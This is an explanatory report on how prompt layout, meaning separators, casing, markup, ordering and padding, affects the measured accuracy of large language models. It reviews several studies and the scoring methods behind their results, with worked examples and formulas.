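# Prompt layout and the accuracy of large language models

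## The parts of a prompt and what counts as a change of layout

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. The prompt is the text that a person or another program gives the model. It can be a single question typed into a chat window, but in commercial software it is more often a template. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes a template as a function with variables that the software fills in for each case. For example, a shop that uses a template to sort its customers' emails sends the same instructions every time, with a new email inserted.

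Prompt layout means how the parts of a prompt are ordered, separated, marked up and spaced, as distinct from what they say. For example, the writer of a template can put the instructions before or after the reference material, under headings or in one long paragraph. A careful human reader would usually give the same answer whatever the layout. The studies test whether language models do too. They keep the information and the correct answer fixed and change only the layout, to find out how much accuracy changes and which features of the layout affect it.

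The advice developers get on prompt layout is loose. Google Cloud's guide to prompt design says that ordering, labelling and delimiters can all affect the quality of responses. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide says that reference material usually belongs near the end of the prompt, because it changes from one request to the next. For inputs of 20,000 tokens or more, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting long documents near the top, above the instructions and the question. These cases differ somewhat, but a developer with a long policy document could fairly read OpenAI's and Anthropic's advice as opposite.

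### The parts, and how they reach the model

Most prompts in these studies have some or all of five parts. The instruction tells the model what to do. The schema lists the allowed labels or fields of the answer. The context is the material the model must consult, such as a passage, a policy or a table. The question is the item the model must respond to, which in a sorting task is the text to label. The fifth part, the answer options, appears in multiple-choice tests. In a sorting task, the labels in the schema serve as the options.

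Some sources use other names for these parts. Schulhoff and colleagues call the instruction a "directive" and discourage the word "context" because it can also mean everything the model processes at once. This report uses "context" only in the narrower sense. *PromptPrism* (2025), a taxonomy of prompts, puts the schema under "output constraints". Google Cloud gives "layout" as another name for the form of the response, but in this report, asking for a table instead of a sentence changes the instruction, not the layout.

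Software usually sends the parts in separate messages. A system message (OpenAI's current term is "developer message") holds the developer's standing rules, and a user message holds the current request. OpenAI gives the developer's message priority where the two conflict. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used software library, explains that the software joins all the messages into a single sequence and inserts special markers to show where each begins and who wrote it. The markers differ between models, even between two models built from the same base. Moving a sentence from the system message to the user message therefore changes both its position and the marker before it.

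The units of that sequence are tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of one. OpenAI puts the average for English at about four characters. Spaces, capitals and line breaks all affect how text is divided into tokens and encoded. For example, "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can all have different encodings. In UNC Charlotte's course notes, *BPE Tokenization using tiktoken*, a comma followed by a line break is one token, while a line break after a plain word is a separate token. So an edit that a reader would hardly notice can give the model a different input. In *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 small text edits for testing models, Tran (2026) doubled some of the spaces in a short science question, which increased its length from 7 tokens to 9.

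Prompts also differ in whether they contain worked examples. A zero-shot prompt has none. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), it consists of the task instructions and the item to solve. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the item. Despite the name, there can be many of them, and the same evaluation used 100, 200 or 300.

The difference between few-shot and zero-shot prompts matters for layout because each example in a few-shot prompt repeats the format. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built their few-shot prompts as an instruction, then $n$ solved examples, then the item to solve, all in one format. Changing a colon to a dash therefore changes the prompt in $n+1$ places. The examples also have an order, which Sclar and colleagues had to hold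 fixed. Zero-shot prompts avoid both complications, and few-shot results may not hold for them.

Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. If it sorts 800 of 1,000 emails correctly in one layout and 760 in another, accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, a loss of 4 percentage points (and of 5% of the original score, a figure that some papers report instead). For a set of layouts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ with accuracies $m(p_1), \dots, m(p_n)$, Sclar and colleagues define the spread as

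$$\max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i),$$

the gap between the best layout and the worst. Adding layouts to the set can raise the spread but never lower it, so a spread over 10 layouts and a spread over 300 are not directly comparable. Accuracy also depends on how the researcher reads off the answer, for instance from the text the model writes or, in log-likelihood scoring, from the probability it gives each option.

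### One task in three layouts

Suppose the shop wants each email about a return sorted under one of three labels. A structured prompt, with its parts in separate, labelled sections, could look like this:

```
INSTRUCTION
Choose the label that fits the customer's email.
Answer with the label only.

LABELS
The allowed labels are refund, exchange and refuse.

RETURNS POLICY
For 30 days after delivery, the shop refunds unused items.
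From day 31 to day 60 after delivery, the shop exchanges unused items.
More than 60 days after delivery, the shop refuses returns.

EMAIL
My kettle arrived 40 days ago, and I have not used it.
Can I send the kettle back?
```

The correct label is "exchange". Here are the same sentences run together in a scattered order:

```
From day 31 to day 60 after delivery, the shop exchanges unused items. Can I send the kettle back? Answer with the label only. More than 60 days after delivery, the shop refuses returns. My kettle arrived 40 days ago, and I have not used it. The allowed labels are refund, exchange and refuse. For 30 days after delivery, the shop refunds unused items. Choose the label that fits the customer's email.
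```

A third version keeps the sections and adds text that has no bearing on the task:

```
INSTRUCTION
Choose the label that fits the customer's email.
Answer with the label only.

ABOUT THE SHOP
The shop opened in 1998 and has branches in two towns.
Its bestselling kettle comes in four colours.

LABELS
The allowed labels are refund, exchange and refuse.

RETURNS POLICY
For 30 days after delivery, the shop refunds unused items.
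From day 31 to day 60 after delivery, the shop exchanges unused items.
More than 60 days after delivery, the shop refuses returns.

EMAIL
My kettle arrived 40 days ago, and I have not used it.
Can I send the kettle back?
```

The scattered prompt is disordered, and the one with the extra section on the shop's history is padded, though people would call both cluttered. A prompt can be disordered and padded at once.

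Both rewrites are content-preserving because they neither add nor remove information that the task needs, and the answer is still "exchange". The disordered version has lost its four headings, but its sentences are worded so that the role of each is clear without them. If the instruction had said "the email below", scattering the parts would have made it false. If the customer had written "Your colleague told me refunds run for 90 days", the headings would have been necessary, because without them a model could take the claim for part of the policy. Padding can also change the content, since a sentence such as "In December the shop allows 45 days for refunds" looks like filler but could change the answer.

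Researchers therefore have to check that their edits are harmless. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which tests how much small edits affect models' performance, accepts an edit if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. The researchers had a second language model apply this rule to 2,400 questions with typos, deleted small words, or merged or split words, and it found five failures. Most came from damage to a critical phrase, such as a split inside "greater than". Three human experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with the model 94% of the time.

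Tran used a stricter rule, having a judge model check whether the edited text kept its original meaning. Edits to spacing, markup and padding passed every time. Edits that put an emotional plea or a persona before the question often failed, though such an edit can leave the correct answer unchanged and so pass the rule in *Brittlebench*. Tran's check used only six source texts, so the pass rates are weak evidence, but the two rules can disagree about whether adding a persona preserves the content.

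### Four kinds of change, and two that are something else

The smallest changes of layout are to spaces, separators and casing. Sclar and colleagues wrote a formal grammar for them. In a format such as "Passage: … || Answer: …", each field has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (the colon and space) and a slot for text, and "||" joins the fields. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors, so only separators, spaces, casing and the style of list numbering can vary. In the email prompt, "EMAIL" might become "Email:" or "email -". They chose not to let synonyms replace the descriptors, to guarantee that the meaning stayed the same.

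Markup is notation that shows structure, such as headings and bullets in Markdown, tags in XML, fields in JSON, or the rows of a table. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, generated thousands of facts about invented star systems, guilds and creatures and presented the same facts in four ways: as Markdown, as plain text with the Markdown removed, as a table and as prose. Markdown took about 26% more tokens than plain text, prose 22% more and the table 37% more, so a comparison of markup is usually also a comparison of lengths. It is also doubtful that the prose version changes only the markup, since turning "founded: 1204" into a sentence means adding words.

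Changes of order and placement move text without rewording it. The policy can go before or after the email, and the label definitions can go in the system message, the user message or the schema. Many providers let a developer send a schema separately from the messages, with a free-text description attached to each field. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) moved identical definitions of four made-up labels between the system message, the user message and a field description. Because the labels were nonsense words ("tomil", "varek"), a model could not infer their meaning from the names and had to use the definitions wherever they appeared.

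Added text is the last of the four, and ranges from whole irrelevant paragraphs to a few characters. *Brittlebench*, for example, pads each end of the prompt with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks.

Published categories often don't match these distinctions. Romanou and colleagues sort their edits into word manipulation, augmentation, padding and paraphrase, and they count both extra spaces and typos as word manipulation. Tran classes doubled spaces as formatting but random runs of spaces as word-level noise. An average over a mixed category is a poor measure of the effect of layout, because some of the edits change the words themselves.

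Rewording a prompt is not a change of layout, even when the meaning stays the same. "Pick the category that suits this message" means the same as the instruction in the email prompt, but any difference in accuracy could come from the choice of words. Adding useful detail is not a change of layout either. Anthropic advises developers to replace a bare ban on ellipses with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce them. That may well work better, but the reason would be the extra information. A line in the email prompt saying that a part-used day counts as a whole one would be the same sort of addition. So would worked examples, which *Beyond Prompt Content* (2025), a paper describing a method for improving prompts automatically, treats as part of a prompt's content rather than its format. People who tidy a prompt tend to clarify it as they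 go, so when they compare results before and after, they credit the headings with the effect of the clarification.

### What each part can draw on

Order has a special status among the four kinds, because of how most language models read. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its representation, and revises that list layer by layer by mixing in information from other tokens. The step that does the mixing is attention. Under causal attention, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. If $s_{ij}$ scores how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

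$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad a_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i.$$

Take a toy prompt with three parts, the policy, the email and the labels, in two opposite orders. Besides its own earlier tokens, each part can draw on the following:

| Part | Order: policy, email, labels | Order: labels, email, policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | nothing | labels and email |
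| Email | policy | labels |
| Labels | policy and email | nothing |
| Answer | all three | all three |

When the policy comes first, the model computes its representation of "exchange" after the text stating that exchanges run from day 31 to day 60 and that the kettle arrived 40 days ago. When the labels come first, the model computes it without this information, as one word in a list of three, and later tokens can use that representation but can't change it.

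This may still do harm, even though the bottom row shows that the answer comes last and can draw on everything. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) studied reading tests with a context, a question and answer options. Putting the options before the context lowered the accuracy of small open models by about 14 points on average. They explain that in this order the model forms its representations of the options without the evidence, so it has to match all the evidence to the options in the single step that produces the answer. A model that writes out its reasoning first has more steps for this matching, because each new token comes after the whole prompt and can draw on the policy and the labels together.

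Causal attention does not lead to similar predictions about the other kinds of change. It gives no reason to expect higher accuracy from a table than from a list, or any effect from a doubled space.

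## Experiments that change separators, casing and markup but not wording

Removing a colon from a prompt removes no information, and causal attention gives no reason to expect the change to matter, so experiments have to establish whether it does. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues published the study that shaped most later work. They reported that changes to punctuation, spacing and casing could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is for the task with the widest gap, tested on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from the same year, with worked examples in the prompt. The median gap in the same experiments was 7.5 points.

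### Generating formats and searching through them

The grammar that generates the formats can end a descriptor such as "Passage" with a colon, a double colon, a dash, a line break or one of several other separators. It can label answer options with letters, digits or Roman numerals, in various brackets. Sclar and colleagues took these values from prompts that people had written, and added rules against odd combinations. If the option labels change from A and B to I and II, any mention of them in the instruction changes too. Some of the formats are still unlikely in practice, such as those that put a semicolon straight after a full stop.

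They tested the formats on 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with written instructions. Nineteen were multiple-choice and 34 asked for a label, as the email prompt does. The models were three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each prompt contained one or five solved examples, the same ones for every format. The main results for the open models use log-likelihood scoring. OpenAI did not give access to all of GPT-3.5's probabilities, so they checked whether its written answer began with the correct one (prefix matching).

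Testing 320 formats on 1,000 items would take 320,000 runs for each task and model. To save runs, Sclar and colleagues treated the search as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and wants to find the best one without wasting coins on the rest. Their procedure, FormatSpread, uses a method called Thompson sampling. For format $i$, let $N_i$ be the number of items tried so far and $S_i$ the number the model got right. In each round the procedure draws a random guess at the accuracy of every format,

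$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\ \beta_i + N_i - S_i),$$

and tries the format with the highest guess on a fresh batch of items. The Beta distribution is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that narrows as the counts grow. Its starting values normally put the mean at the accuracy of the task's original format, with $\beta_i = 5$. If that accuracy is 60%, then $\alpha_i = 7.5$. A format that gets 16 of its first 20 items right moves to Beta(23.5, 9), which has a mean of 72%, so it will probably come up again soon. A format with a poor record rarely comes up again. Half of the budget goes on finding the best format, and the other half, which starts from the same counts, on finding the worst.

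In a check with 51,200 runs per task, this method came within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the runs equally among the formats came within 4 points.

### Typical and extreme gaps

With 10 random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. For a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. The spread remained with larger models, with five examples instead of one, and after instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions).

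Sclar and colleagues found a gap larger than 76 points when they searched 320 formats with LLaMA-2-70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. The median spread was 17.1 points and the maximum was 87.6. GPT-3.5, also tested on 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2. Searching more formats can only raise the spread, yet GPT-3.5's median was below the 7.5 points found with only 10 formats, so it was probably steadier than the open models.

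Some of the big differences came from a single edit:

| Edit to the format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Number the sentences A and B instead of I and II | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Remove the space after a double colon | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| Change "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |

Sclar and colleagues picked these examples because they are striking, but across all 53 tasks, only 11% of single edits changed accuracy by 5 points or more under log-likelihood scoring, and 24% did under prefix matching.

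The study found no rule for which edits help. The separator after the descriptor had the most influence on its own, but the choice of separator made a strong difference on only 22% of the tasks analysed. Casing alone made no strong difference on any of them, so the 10-point gain in the last row of the table is no reason to prefer lower case. Improving a format one edit at a time does not work well either. For each of 24 tasks, the researchers took 300 chains of three formats, with one edit between each format and the next, and checked how often accuracy rose twice or fell twice in a row. This happened in about 33% of chains, which is what a random order would give.

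Formats that worked better on one model often did not work better on another. If one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B in 57% of cases and on Falcon-7B in 56%, where chance would give 50%. Between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the figure was 61%. A researcher who compares two models in one fixed format may therefore favour one of them by accident. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points in one format, the model that lost won by at least 2 points in another format about 14% of the time.

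### The same prompt as plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested two GPT-3.5 and two GPT-4 models on four prompt formats that developers choose between. Each prompt had a persona, instructions, examples, a description of the output and the user's request. The plain-text version ran these together, the Markdown version put them under headings, and the YAML (a notation of names, colons and indents) and JSON versions wrote them as fields.

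The table shows the gap, in points, between the best and worst of the four formats. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. The third task is to list the people, organisations and places in a financial text. In the fourth, FIND, the model must work out a hidden function from five inputs and their outputs.

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k | GPT-4 32k | GPT-4 Turbo preview |
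|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.7 (JSON over Markdown) | 8.7 (JSON over Markdown) | 3.5 (Markdown over JSON) | 7.3 (Markdown over JSON) |
| HumanEval | 19.5 (JSON over plain) | 20.7 (JSON over plain) | 54.3 (plain over JSON) | 3.7 (Markdown over plain) |
| Names in financial text | 12.6 (plain over YAML) | 15.0 (plain over YAML) | 6.0 (YAML over plain) | 4.4 (YAML over plain) |
| FIND | 10.7 (plain over Markdown) | 10.7 (plain over Markdown) | 4.5 (plain over Markdown) | 0.6 (Markdown over plain) |

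On MMLU and the financial texts, the best format for GPT-3.5 was the worst for GPT-4. The formats mostly ranked similarly for the two models within each generation. The reversal between generations is better evidence that the best format differs between models than the near-chance figures for LLaMA-2 and Falcon, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions and only four formats were compared.

He and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to format. Most of the table fits that conclusion, but the 54-point gap for GPT-4 32k on HumanEval clearly does not. When they read the outputs, they found that with the JSON prompt this model usually wrote its reasoning and then stopped before producing any code. Without JSON, its gap is 8 points. The code translation results also fit the conclusion less well. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, the gaps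 were 7 to 12 points for the GPT-3.5 models and 7 to 15 for the GPT-4 models.

The best-known number from this paper is that JSON raised accuracy by 42% over Markdown. It comes from a figure caption about GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k on one MMLU subject, international law. The caption does not specify whether the 42% is relative or in points, but such percentages elsewhere in the paper are plainly relative. For example, He and colleagues describe a rise from about 5 to 16 on FIND as a 200% improvement. If the 42% is also relative, a model that scored 50% with Markdown would score 71% with JSON, a gain of 21 points. Across all of MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k gained 8.7 points, a relative gain of 17%. The abstract also gives a figure of up to 40% for GPT-3.5 on code translation, but the largest gap in the results is 12 BLEU points, a relative gain of 18%.

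Another problem is that the financial task's YAML prompt, as printed in the appendix, lacks a sample answer and the instruction on what to answer if there are no entities. The other three versions contain both, so this comparison is not purely one of markup. The GPT-3.5 models did worst with YAML on this task, but the GPT-4 models did best with it, so the omissions can't explain everything.

### One character between the examples

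Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, made the narrowest change of all. A few-shot prompt needs something between one solved example and the next, usually a line break. They tried 30 different characters in that place, including the line break, the comma, "#" and "?", and left everything else in the prompt alone. The open models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, in versions tuned to follow instructions, and the tests were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. They also ran GPT-4o on MMLU. The spreads, in points, were:

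| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

These are very large effects for one character, at least on MMLU. But the same characters moved Qwen by less than 2 points on ARC-Challenge, so a model's sensitivity depends on the benchmark. A few low-scoring characters account for much of the spread. GPT-4o scored 33% with a question mark and 49% with a colon, while the other 28 characters gave between 61% and 79%.

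Su and colleagues write that changing only this character can put any model in the lead, but that is true only if each model can have a different one. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B with a line break (52%) beats Qwen with "#" (42%). A benchmark would normally give all the models the same character. When the three small models share a character in the full MMLU results, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 characters, Gemma leads with the other five, and Llama never leads.

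They recommend the line break and the exclamation mark, which did best on average with the small open models. With GPT-4o, however, the exclamation mark was the third-worst character, and the line break scored slightly below the model's average. Similar differences between models appeared with LLaMA-2 and Falcon in 2023, and with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2024.

They also tried to reduce the effect by adding a line at the top of the prompt naming the character that separated the examples. Average accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and test, by between 1.5 and 28 points. They describe this as a gain in robustness, but the spread narrowed in only five of the nine. On CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 30% to 58%, while its spread grew from 29 points to 46. The line also adds information, so it is not a change of layout. For ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA it was an entirely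 new description of the task, including a notice that solved questions would follow, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with the separator.

Their other attempt was to fine-tune a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on data with randomly varying separators. They report that it failed because the model did no better than one given ordinary fine-tuning. But the model with ordinary fine-tuning already scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU whichever separator they used, which left little variation to remove. It also scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B did with its best separator. These results show that a small model need not have a spread of 20 points. Su and colleagues give no results for the 3B model before fine-tuning, however, so it is unclear whether the training removed the sensitivity or this model never had much.

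### Whether the score moved or the ability did

Experiments with separators change only the format and keep the items, examples and wording the same, so if accuracy changes by far more than chance would produce, the format caused it. Gaps of 10 or 20 points on thousands of questions leave little doubt that format affects the measured score. Smaller gaps on smaller tests are weaker evidence. *PromptPrism* compared delimiters and reported scores between about 51 and 57, but the differences were not statistically significant.

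The change in score is harder to interpret. On one of the two-option tasks that Sclar and colleagues used, LLaMA-2-70B scored 92% in its best format and 4% in its worst. A model that could no longer tell the options apart would be expected to score about 50%, but in the worst format LLaMA-2-70B ranked the wrong option first on 96% of the items. Unless one option was correct far more often than the other, the format must have reversed the model's ranking.

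In the passage task at the top of the table of single edits, removing the colons raised accuracy by 78 points under log-likelihood scoring. In the companion results for prefix matching, the version with colons was 28 points more accurate. Because the better format depends on the scoring method, it makes little sense to ask which one helps the model understand the passage.

A low score can also mean that the scoring program could not read the answer. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) put the same questions to four models in five templates, each with its own rules for the form of the answer. The average spread over seven tests was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76 points for Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft. The template that asked for bare JSON shows the cause of most of Phi-4's losses. Phi-4 began 85% of its answers with a Markdown code marker, which the template forbade,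 and the program could read only 2.8% of them. Many of the unreadable answers may well have been correct. The templates change the instruction as well as the layout, so the 76 points do not measure the effect of layout alone, and their match with the 2023 headline figure is a coincidence. But Sclar and colleagues also found that, under prefix matching, accuracy tended to fall when fewer of the answers were valid options. An unreadable answer is a real failure for a developer whose software has to read the output, but it does not show that the model misunderstood the question.

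The other open question is how much of this applies to zero-shot prompts and current models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still cites the 76-point gap, and a 45-point gap for Llama-2-70B-chat, as evidence that sensitivity does not vanish with scale, but both numbers come from models released in 2023. Newer evidence comes from *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), which found large gaps in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, but its templates also changed the wording of the prompts.

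None of the three main experiments tested zero-shot prompts or a model released after 2024. Sclar and colleagues always gave at least one example, which repeats the format. He and colleagues' prompts also had a section for examples, although headings and JSON fields occur in zero-shot prompts too. Su and colleagues varied the character that separates examples, which zero-shot prompts don't contain.

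## How much of the measured effect comes from scoring and chance

Phi-4's unreadable answers in Mehta's tests showed that a lower score under a new layout does not have to mean worse answers. The drop may also be small enough to be due to chance. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring explains much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. Romanou and colleagues (2026) still found a lot of sensitivity when models wrote out their answers. The two groups used different prompt edits and measures, and they disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

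### How an answer becomes a score

In log-likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing. The program takes each answer option $o$, made up of tokens $o_1, \dots, o_k$, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to those tokens after the prompt $x$:

$$\log P(o \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log P(o_t \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}).$$

The option with the highest total probability counts as the model's answer. This takes little compute and always produces an answer, but it ignores everything else the model might have written. Suppose a prompt asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option B", and the program compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token. The model will give nearly all its probability to "I", so the program compares only the tiny remainder. The letter it picks may have little to do with the option the model would have chosen.

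Answer extraction applies a fixed rule to the text the model writes. Suppose the shop's developer turns the allowed labels into a numbered list: 1. refund, 2. exchange, 3. refuse. For the email about the kettle, the model used to write "exchange" and now writes "2". A program that looks for the word "exchange" marks this wrong, so measured accuracy could fall to almost zero even if the model sorts every email correctly.

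Some scoring rules give partial credit. On NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, the usual program scores an answer by how many words it shares with the reference answer. Hua and colleagues point out that "Fifty years" earns only half credit if the reference is "50 years".

An LLM judge is a second model that receives the question, the correct answer and the first model's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. It can accept "Fifty years", but it also makes errors, and its decisions depend on its own prompt. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges that grade other models' use of software tools. Changing the format of the judge's prompt moved the scores by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and graded model, whereas changing the judge's sampling settings moved them by at most 0.6. The effect of format differed in size for another pairing, and on hard queries it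 also differed in direction. Matching a short answer to a known correct one is probably easier than grading tool use, but the judge can still affect the score.

### Replacing the scoring program with a judge

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. Four were small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B), and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The researchers first scored the open models by log-likelihood on three multiple-choice tests, and used extraction rules for NarrativeQA and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They then had the models write their answers and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge them.

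The biggest change was on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy across the 12 templates ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Gemma-2 could evidently answer these questions under all the templates, including those where its log-likelihood score was no better than guessing.

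Rankings became steadier too. To compare the order of $K$ models under two templates, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{k} d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)},$$

where $d_k$ is the number of places by which model $k$ moves. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates. Its last column comes from a separate check in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark, and gives the share of questions on which the model was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12.

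| Benchmark | Models ranked | Correlation, original scoring | Correlation, judge | Same correctness under all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | all 7 | no rule available | 0.81 | 88% |

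ARC-Challenge is the most favourable of the multiple-choice tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the four open models still often changed rank when the judge scored their answers. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.90 for GPQA, but across all seven models. The other three are commercial models that usually rank highest, and including them would raise the correlation even if the open models kept changing rank below them.

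The judge seems reliable enough. Three students marked the answers independently, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.92 overall but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge barely changed the results.

The same pattern appeared in older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation across reworded prompts fell from 14 points to 2 when the judge scored the answers, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. In their 2023 study of separators and casing, Sclar and colleagues mainly used log-likelihood scoring on models from the same family. Their other method, prefix matching, is also a rigid rule, so some of the widest gaps they found may have come from the scoring.

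However, the comparison is imperfect, because replacing log-likelihood scoring with a judge changes how the model answers as well as how the researchers mark it. Under log-likelihood scoring the model has to choose an answer immediately, while a judge reads an answer that the model has written out, possibly after some reasoning. The extra tokens may themselves make the model steadier. NarrativeQA and MATH are better tests of the effect of scoring, because the models wrote their answers under both methods. The judge made the rankings steadier on NarrativeQA, but they were already steady on MATH because the extraction program recognized mathematically equal expressions.

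The templates are also a poor test of layout. The 12 multiple-choice templates change the wording of the instruction, the option labels (letters or digits) and the form of the answer all at once, and they always put the question before the options. The NarrativeQA templates differ mostly in style. Only the MATH templates come close to comparing layouts. They use labels such as "Problem:" and "Solution:", a bold heading, or no heading at all, but they also came with different worked examples. None of the templates scatters the parts of the prompt, so the study cannot show that a disordered prompt is harmless.

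The 52% figure for GPQA weakens the argument further. Even with people marking the answers, Gemma-2 got 24 of the 50 questions right under some templates and wrong under others. Hua and colleagues nevertheless cite these checks as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

The 12-way test is strict. If every template had an independent 5% chance of changing the result on a question, the result would stay the same under all 12 only $0.95^{12}$, or 54%, of the time. The questions are also very hard for a model of this size, and answers that are close to guesses change easily. The 52% shows that many answers can change while the average stays steady, but it does not mean that half the answers change when a developer edits a template.

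A single scoring decision can affect a study's results more than the differences between its prompts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) ran three models on 200 MMLU questions with four prompts, eight times each at three sampling settings. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the prompts, and differences between prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses to it ended before the model gave an answer, and including them as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

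### Splitting the variance between questions and prompts

Romanou and colleagues avoided log-likelihood scoring in *Brittlebench* (October 2026 version). The models could reason freely before putting a letter inside an answer tag, and the scoring program read only the tag. The researchers made 15 kinds of edit to six multiple-choice benchmarks and asked how much of the variation in correctness came from the questions and how much from the edits.

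Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly under version $j$ of the prompt and 0 if not. Let $p_i$ be the share of versions under which it gets question $i$ right, and $\bar{p}$ the average of the $p_i$, which is its overall accuracy. Because $Y_{ij}$ is always 0 or 1, its variance is $\bar{p} - \bar{p}^2$. Subtracting and adding the average of $p_i^2$ splits this into two parts:

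$$\bar{p} - \bar{p}^2 = \underbrace{\left(\overline{p_i^2} - \bar{p}^2\right)}_{\text{question difficulty}} + \underbrace{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}.$$

The difficulty term is the variance of the $p_i$, which is large if the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. A question adds to the sensitivity term only if its result changes between versions. The brittleness score is the sensitivity term as a share of the total.

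For example, suppose a model answers ten questions under each of four layouts. It gets six questions right and two wrong under every layout. It gets the ninth right only under layouts 1 and 2, and the tenth only under layouts 3 and 4. Overall accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.21. The two questions whose results depend on the layout contribute $2 \times 0.25 / 10 = 0.05$, so the brittleness score is $0.05 / 0.21$, or about 24%. But the model scores 70% under every layout, so the spread is zero. The brittleness score can therefore be high even when no layout lowers accuracy.

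The brittleness score was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two commercial models from 2025. It was above half on MMLU and GPQA and lower on the other four benchmarks. These scores depend on the choice of edits, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge, and harsher edits would raise them. Many of the edits also change words, so the score does not measure sensitivity to layout.

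The score also contains noise, because the researchers ran each version of each question only once. If a model gets a question right half the time whatever the layout, its results vary across the versions just as they would if it reacted to layout. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates this noise for a simple case in which a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Differences between the questions then contribute a variance of 1/12, and randomness between runs contributes 1/6. Such a model would have a brittleness score of nearly two thirds even if layout had no effect on it.

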